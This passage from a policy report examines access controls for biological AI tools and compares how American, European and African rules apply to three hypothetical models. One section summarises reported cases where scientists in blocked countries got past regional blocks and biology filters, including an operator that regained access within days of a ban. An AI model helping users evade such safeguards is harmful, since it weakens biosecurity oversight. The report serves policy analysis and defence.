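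Both applicants would prefer to download the full model, but they need a specific project to do so. The virologist sends her grant documents, and the group contacts a colleague who knows her plans. The software writer has no grant, no institution to supervise him and no colleague to confirm his plans, so he would probably get only API access. That may be enough, since some APIs let users fine-tune a model with their own data without seeing its weights.

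If the group had rated the model level 2, he could have used the API without any checks. So the rating matters more to him than to the virologist, who would qualify at any level.

Sellers of synthetic DNA often make further checks on risky orders, such as asking for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello consider lighter checks suitable for software because it supplies no physical material. That reasoning depends on someone screening the later DNA order, but American suppliers are not required to screen orders from private customers.

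The checks also confirm the virologist's identity but not her intentions. A scientist in a secret weapons programme could have a real university post, a publication record and a government grant. Monitoring after approval is therefore as important as the initial checks, but Carter and Butchello describe many of the monitoring methods as underdeveloped.

Small laboratories would struggle to do any of this for years, especially as students and staff leave. The framework therefore proposes shared platforms that host many tools and vet users for all of them, with funders paying for some of the computing. Trust could be a problem. Some foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said that some researchers fear that revealing their interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

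### CEPI's engine and the Nairobi workshop

CEPI, the vaccine coalition, is planning managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which would use AI agents to help with every stage of vaccine development, from tracking a pathogen to preparing documents for regulators. Carter and Olsen say that users will include health officials and vaccine manufacturers as well as researchers, and that those who want riskier data or tools will face stricter checks.

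The same access system would protect patient records, company secrets and data covered by international agreements. Users who need the full range of functions would sign contracts with CEPI and its partners. These contracts would give CEPI more control over users than a university has over a stranger who downloads its model, because a vaccine company that broke the rules could lose a valuable partnership.

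CEPI plans to combine vetting with other safeguards. RAND is helping it identify how someone might misuse the engine. The plans also include a federated data system, in which data holders keep their data instead of sending it to a central store, and an AI agent that would monitor for suspicious use. Technical development has just begun, so nobody can yet test whether these safeguards work together.

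CEPI's approach resembles the NTI framework because the two efforts are connected. Sarah Carter co-wrote the framework and advises CEPI on biosecurity, and Sentinel Bio has funded both efforts. CEPI's choice shows that a major funder finds the approach usable, but it is weak evidence of independent agreement.

CEPI held the March 2026 Nairobi workshop with WHO's Regional Office for Africa to discuss the engine and other AI tools for pandemic preparedness. Participants said decisions about who counts as a trusted user or legitimate institution should reflect local circumstances. They also wanted representative, transparent and trusted bodies to oversee those decisions.

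CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance, but such criteria can exclude legitimate users. For example, a rule that applicants must have recent publications would exclude a district hospital laboratory that diagnoses Lassa fever every week but never publishes. If staff can make exceptions, they can admit the laboratory, but they may also favour people they already know.

CEPI could reduce the conflict by publishing several equivalent ways to meet each requirement. For example, a letter from a health ministry could count as much as a list of papers. A panel with African members could decide cases that fit none of the published options. CEPI is still developing its approach to governance, so African institutions have a chance to influence these rules before the engine is in use.

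### Trusted-access programmes run by companies

AI companies already decide which scientists may use their strongest biology models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, through a trusted-access programme on 16 April 2026 (Teran, 2026, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*). Early partners included Moderna, Amgen and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation.

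Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit help in risky areas. Vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, and researchers apply for its advanced biology features through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company developed its biology access programme with the US government. Officials therefore have some influence over access even without a public rule.

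Scientists outside such a programme can lose much of a new model's help with biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

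Anthropic justified the block with its own tests, which indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. Outsiders have had little chance to check such judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that later model's chemical and biological risks, although outsiders had examined other dangers. Independent testing would help both the public and excluded scientists, because a company can be too lax or too cautious.

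Vetted users also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. A drug company may not want another firm to hold its unpublished designs for a month. Anthropic is developing a version that would run the checks inside the customer's storage.

Some companies restrict access mainly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API, but only academic and other non-commercial users may download the weights. This arrangement resembles NTI's framework, except that a drug company would not qualify for the download even if it had an excellent safety record.

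### Scientists who got past regional blocks

Anthropic blocks access to its models from some countries. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report mentioned earlier, describes five cases in which scientists in those countries got past the blocks and used the models for work that could also help a weapons programme. The report does not say that any of them broke into a trusted-access programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

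The other safeguards had mixed results. In a case involving bird flu, filters kept the researcher from using the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another case, a user took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on a different group of viruses with the more capable Opus 5. The filter largely did not hinder two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new molecules that might become medicines.

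One operator that served dozens of life-science researchers regained access within days of an account ban in May 2026. Other companies' models had looser safeguards, so a refusal from Claude did not necessarily stop the work.

Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The cases partly support this conclusion. A filter that checks one technical question at a time often cannot distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project, so information about the user and the institution should help. But the people in these cases were working scientists, and at least one had a credible institution. In a supported country, a similar researcher might have passed an affiliation test. Anthropic runs a trusted-user programme, so it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

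Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have access to such capable models (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). He said companies must deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because those countries continue to develop biological weapons.

A ban on whole countries is easier to apply than a judgement about each scientist, and it does not depend on spotting disguised projects. But it would also exclude many people doing harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Refusing only institutions with military ties would exclude fewer people, though some governments hide such ties.

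### How many tools are open

Few biological AI models have any of these controls. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, counts 1,196 models released since September 2024. It searched academic databases, found about 34,000 possible papers, and used language models to select the relevant ones and extract the details. Staff then manually reviewed 72 prominent models and every entry that reported a safeguard.

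About 23% of the models had open weights. Developers more often published the code for running a model (58%) or its training data (46%), and 3.8% of models were available only through an API. A skilled user with enough computing power can rebuild a model from its code and data, so outsiders could probably obtain more models than the 23% with open weights.

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models it reviewed, and more than half of those with safeguards were leading large language models. Excluding leading language models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Epoch AI did not test the safeguards, so its count includes Evo 2's data filtering, which another team partly undid.

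Many of these tools design ordinary drugs or enzymes and would need no access checks under the NTI framework, so the low percentage is less alarming than it appears. The count also relies on published papers, so it provides little information about models that drug companies keep private.

The survey of 57 leading tools described earlier, a risk index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gives a better idea of how many dangerous tools are open. Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the team drew the tools from eight categories and scored each on how useful its abilities would be for misuse, and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 "Red" tools of high concern and 15 "Amber" tools that need individual follow-up. The share of Red tools that Chan and colleagues report as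 fully open equals eight of the 13, few enough for experts to examine individually.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues) points out that the index does not name the tools it assessed. Other researchers therefore cannot check the ratings, though a public list could help an attacker choose a tool. RAND is building a regularly updated successor, for which it would publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments. Epoch AI has similarly removed the information on safeguards from its public database and offers it to researchers with a legitimate interest.

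### The case for open release and the case for checks

Scientists have practical reasons to publish whole models. Reviewers can test the claims, other teams can correct mistakes, and a laboratory can keep using a tool after its makers lose interest. Many journals and funders also require authors to share their data and software. Researchers told Carter and Butchello that managed access had limited where they could publish or forced them to negotiate with editors.

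New tools often build on old ones. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models it examined were fine-tuned versions of existing models, and that 58 of these came from one open family, ESM-2. If ESM-2's weights had been private, many of the teams behind those 58 models would have had to train a model from scratch or ask permission for each project.

Secrecy also has a drawback for security. Teran notes that outsiders know less about what proprietary tools can do, which could make it harder to decide how to govern them.

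Supporters of checks reply that open release is permanent, while a developer can loosen a restriction later if it proves unnecessary. They also argue that a well-run API could reach more people than an open model. Running a large model takes expensive computers and technical skill, and an API with a simple interface can serve biologists who have neither.

AI agents make it harder to decide whether to restrict a biological tool. They are increasingly able to run specialist tools for users, which is a reason to restrict access. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may also become able to imitate a restricted tool using published papers and open software, in which case restricting the original would achieve less.

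Uneven rules create a similar problem among chatbots. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds that a few closed models have the strongest safeguards, and argues that these safeguards provide little practical security if capable open-weight models answer the questions that the closed models refuse.

Checks on users are most useful for a tool that has unusual abilities and no open equivalent, particularly one that depends on new laboratory data. For a general protein model that resembles several free ones, checks would inconvenience thousands of scientists and barely slow an attacker. NTI's level 2 seems too strict for such models. Funders could require checks at levels 3 and 4 as a condition of their grants and leave the other models open.

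### Whether affiliation tests shut out poorer countries

An affiliation test works best for people at institutions the reviewer has heard of. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one participant in their project called for free or cheap access for every legitimate user. They rely on whoever runs the tool to decide in good faith.

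Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted plan for researchers. To register, an applicant must lead research at an academic or non-profit institution, and can then add other members of the laboratory. This rule governs the discount, not access to restricted biology features, but a similar rule for those features could exclude a government outbreak laboratory, or a capable young scientist whose supervisor never applied.

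Releasing a tool's weights openly would not put all researchers on equal terms either. Computing power is so scarce at African universities that their researchers may gain more from a hosted tool than from free weights they would have to run themselves. However, they would then depend on a foreign host that could change its prices or close their accounts.

The risk of unfair exclusion is greatest at levels 3 and 4, where a developer has to judge someone's reasons or project. These levels include the virus models most useful in an outbreak, so a few wrong refusals could do real damage. A developer might also assign a harmless tool too high a level out of caution, which would mainly harm people who find it hard to prove their credentials.

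Regional institutions could vouch for researchers whom foreign companies do not know. Africa CDC already certifies biosafety and biosecurity professionals, and developers could accept that certificate as one form of evidence that a researcher is legitimate. Computational biologists who have never worked in a laboratory may not have the certificate, but the agency could also confirm that an institution exists and does relevant work. Unless developers paid for this service, it would take staff away from laboratory safety.

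Applicants also need a way to challenge a refusal. A developer could give its reasons, offer a second review by someone outside the company and publish approval rates by country. If qualified applicants from Kenya or Senegal were refused much more often than those from Germany, the rates would show a problem that no single applicant could prove. Companies may resist publishing these rates, but funders could make publication a condition of paying for a tool, and CEPI could start with its own engine.

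## Three models under the American, European and African rules

A team developing a single biological AI model may have to deal with a funder, a regulator and a DNA supplier, each subject to a different government's rules. The three hypothetical models in this section show how the rules in place in December 2026 combine, and where none applies.

- Model A is a chatbot. A company with annual revenue above $500 million trained it with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has signed the EU's code of practice.
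- Model B generates genomes. A university trained it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a US federal grant and wants to publish the weights.
- Model C is a small protein model. A public health institute in an African Union member state took an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own new measurements of a local virus.

Suppose people in all three regions can use each model. The last question in each group is about a user who designs DNA with the model and then orders it from a supplier. The American screening rules in those rows take full effect only in October 2027.

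| Model and question | United States | European Union | African Union and its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Must anyone be told? | Yes: the public before release, and California's emergency office about internal use and serious incidents | Yes: the AI Office | No AU duty |
| A: Must it be tested for biological risk? | The company must assess the risk by its own published method; federal tests are voluntary | Yes | No AU duty |
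| A: May the weights be released? | Yes, with a public report | Yes, if the company can justify the risk | Yes |
| A: Who may use it? | The company decides, unless export controls apply | The company decides, as part of its safeguards | The company decides, within US export controls |
| A: What happens to a DNA order? | Screening if the buyer takes federal life-sciences money | No duty yet; screening under the proposed Biotech Act | No AU rule |
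| B: Must anyone be told? | Only the funder, in a signed statement about dangerous experiments | Probably nobody | No AU duty |
| B: Must it be tested for biological risk? | No | Probably not | No AU duty |
| B: May the weights be released? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: Who may use it? | Anyone, unless the university or funder sets limits | Anyone, on the same terms | Anyone, on the same terms |
| B: What happens to a DNA order? | The university must use a certified supplier; a private buyer need not | No duty yet; screening under the proposed Biotech Act | No AU rule |
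| C: Must anyone be told? | Nobody, unless US money supports the institute | Nobody | Only if national law requires it |
| C: Must it be tested for biological risk? | No, but a US funder may assess the institute | No | No AU duty; the AI strategy proposes an ethics board |
| C: May the weights be released? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless national law or a data agreement forbids it |
| C: Who may use the model or its data? | No general rule; Biosecurity Data Levels are only a proposal | No general rule for pathogen data | The institute decides, within national law |
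| C: What happens to a DNA order? | Perhaps a certified supplier only, if US money supports the institute | No duty yet; screening by EU suppliers under the proposed Biotech Act | No AU rule |

### Model A: public reports in California, confidential ones in Brussels

Although federal policy has moved away from regulating AI, American law makes more of Model A's risk assessment public than European law does. California requires developers to publish their reports, whereas similar duties under the AI Act involve disclosure directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Publication lets outside scientists criticise the assessment, but the company may remove sensitive details from it. The AI Office sees much more, but outsiders cannot check its judgement.

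California puts some limits on what a company can hide. The law requires the company to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The company would therefore have the same duties in Paris as in San Francisco. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It will also require the company to register with the state (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

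None of the three systems forbids the company from publishing Model A's weights. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so the company would have to publish its risk report before the weights or at the same time. The EU code is stricter, since the company must show that the risk would be acceptable even after users had removed the safeguards.

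Suppose a small firm then downloads Model A and fine-tunes it on virology papers. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, so the firm would probably not qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original compute, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Few firms could afford that much compute, and fine-tuning needs far less. Both systems therefore rely on the original company to foresee what others might do with its model.

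The American government also has some power over who uses Model A in Africa, since export controls like those that affected Mythos 5 could cut off a laboratory in Dakar from the model. Neither Senegal nor the African Union would have a say in the decision.

### Model B: strict grant conditions that stop at the laboratory

The university trained Model B with 20 times the compute of the 2023 order's reporting threshold for biological models, yet nobody has to test the model for biological risk. The university's federal grant has strict conditions, but they mostly concern organisms and DNA orders.

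The university would probably have to give its funder one document, a written statement from the lead researcher that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, because the July 2026 policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics. The statement would be true, since the U.S. Government's definition of such research requires work with a biological agent, such as a microbe or a component of one, and a computer file is neither. The government's review body might audit the statement, but it would check whether the project involved dangerous experiments, not what Model B could design.

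The university's lawyers might still hesitate over publishing the weights, because one sentence in the policy directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. They could argue that this includes the weights of a model that is good at designing viruses. However, the sentence does not mention models, and the policy has no test for deciding which weights would be too dangerous, so the university could reasonably conclude that it was free to publish.

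In Europe, the language test probably excludes Model B from the rules for general-purpose models, as it does ESM3. If a broader reading of the rules did cover Model B, the university would have to test it for biological risk only if the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model, because its training compute is a fifth of the threshold for systemic risk.

California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. For now, the law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller foundation models. The university is not a frontier developer, so even this voluntary provision does not apply to it.

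A private company that downloads Model B can still order DNA from a supplier that does no screening. Its order may go through checks anyway, because members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, share a protocol for screening sequences and customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the consortium has not yet decided how to adapt this protocol to the new federal policy.

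### Model C: American rules that follow American money

Model C is the smallest of the three and is subject to the fewest duties, but it may need testing most. Its training data includes new experimental results on a human virus, which could place it at level 3 or 4 of the access framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI. A regulator could not learn this from the compute used for Model A or Model B.

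Model C's unexpected answers are in the American column because the July policy covers federally funded research abroad as well as at home. If research abroad could reasonably threaten public health or security and the host country's oversight is inadequate, a US agency may fund it only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it. Few African countries have strong oversight of dual-use research, so many projects there could need such an assessment. An American official might then be the only person outside the institute to review its plans.

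It is less clear whether training Model C would trigger this assessment. The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research, but it does not prohibit risky foreign research either, only requiring an assessment first. An agency could therefore decide that the institute still needed a review despite the exemption for computational work.

The policy could also affect an institute that paid for Model C with its own money. It defines life-sciences funding to include money for research capacity, such as the renovation of a high-containment laboratory, and a research institution as any legal entity, including a government agency. Read literally, these definitions would require an African institute whose laboratory was renovated with American money to appoint a contact official, set up a review committee and train its researchers every year. Guidance from the funding agencies will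 matter a great deal, because a small institute may not have five qualified people for the committee.

It is also unclear whether the American rule on DNA orders covers African institutes. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the rule applies to "subrecipients" of federal money as well as direct recipients. An African institute that received part of an American university's federal grant would seem to be a subrecipient. But according to 王, Gigi Gronvall takes the policy to apply only within the United States. Until the government clarifies this, the institute would be wise to choose from the public list of certified suppliers that the Department of Health and Human Services is to maintain, because using another supplier might put its funding at risk.

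The African rules cover data more than models. The institute holds measurements that nobody else has, and in some countries national law would let the government demand a share of the benefits from a foreign company that wanted to use them. The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement could require the institute to share the virus's genome quickly, but the institute might still be free to withhold the measurements and to publish a model trained on them. A government that restricted only the data would not prevent the institute from publishing the model.

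### How the choice of legal tool changes the answers

Many of these differences come from each system's main legal tools: public money and state law in the United States, market regulation in the European Union, and coordination between governments in the African Union.

If a private foundation had paid for Model B and the university took no federal life-sciences money, the American conditions on its experiments and DNA orders would no longer apply. The outcome under the European rules would be the same, because they don't depend on who paid.

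If Model A's company used the chatbot only internally, it might avoid some of the European duties, but California would still expect a summary of the risks, normally every three months. If Model C's institute were in a country that had adopted Africa CDC's model legal framework as national law, its laboratory work might need official approval, even with no change in the AU's own policy.

The reach of state law also depends on how much compute developers use. Crowell & Moring report that a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. State law will therefore cover many more chatbots, but a version of Model B trained with ten times as much compute would still be below the threshold.

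The three descriptions fit only loosely. The California, New York and Illinois laws are market regulation, closer to the AI Act than to federal grant conditions. S. 3741, the Senate bill on synthetic DNA, would apply the same approach to gene suppliers nationwide. California's law also allows for coordination with Washington, because the state can let a company report incidents under a federal standard at least as strict as its own.

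The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and its proposed Biotech Act would use public money to support favoured projects. The African Union's cybersecurity treaty binds the states that have ratified it.

A shared technical standard for screening DNA orders could make the choice of legal tool less important. Hopkins recommends aligning American screening requirements with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A supplier could then use much the same process for a university in Ohio, a company in Belgium and an institute in Ghana. The standard would not be binding, so each government would still need some way to enforce screening.

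### How each system's aims shape its rules

The governments have different priorities, which their legal tools do not explain. American federal policy aims to protect national security and keep the country's technological lead. The July policy begins with the need to maintain American leadership in biotechnology, which helps explain why it is stricter about where Model B's team works than about what the model can design.

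The AI Act is closer to product safety law. Model A's company must gather evidence that the model is safe enough, submit that evidence to a regulator and keep it up to date, much as a manufacturer would for a machine. This works well once officials have agreed what the product is, but a product outside the legal category, such as Model B, may need no safety evidence.

The African Union's strategy is mainly about fair access and capacity, so its first priority for Model C would be to help the institute build it. The institute could therefore receive public support for the model before anyone had asked what else it could do.

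These aims overlap too. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, so the law that regulates Model A may also one day help a small laboratory train a model. The EU's proposed Biotech Act combines industrial policy with biosecurity, and Africa CDC's training for laboratory staff covers security as well as safety.

The aims are most likely to conflict over Model C. During an outbreak, the AU's strategy would favour sharing it quickly with neighbouring countries, while an American funder might want to finish assessing the institute first. The institute could compromise by hosting Model C itself and approving nearby public health laboratories in advance, if it had the computers and staff.
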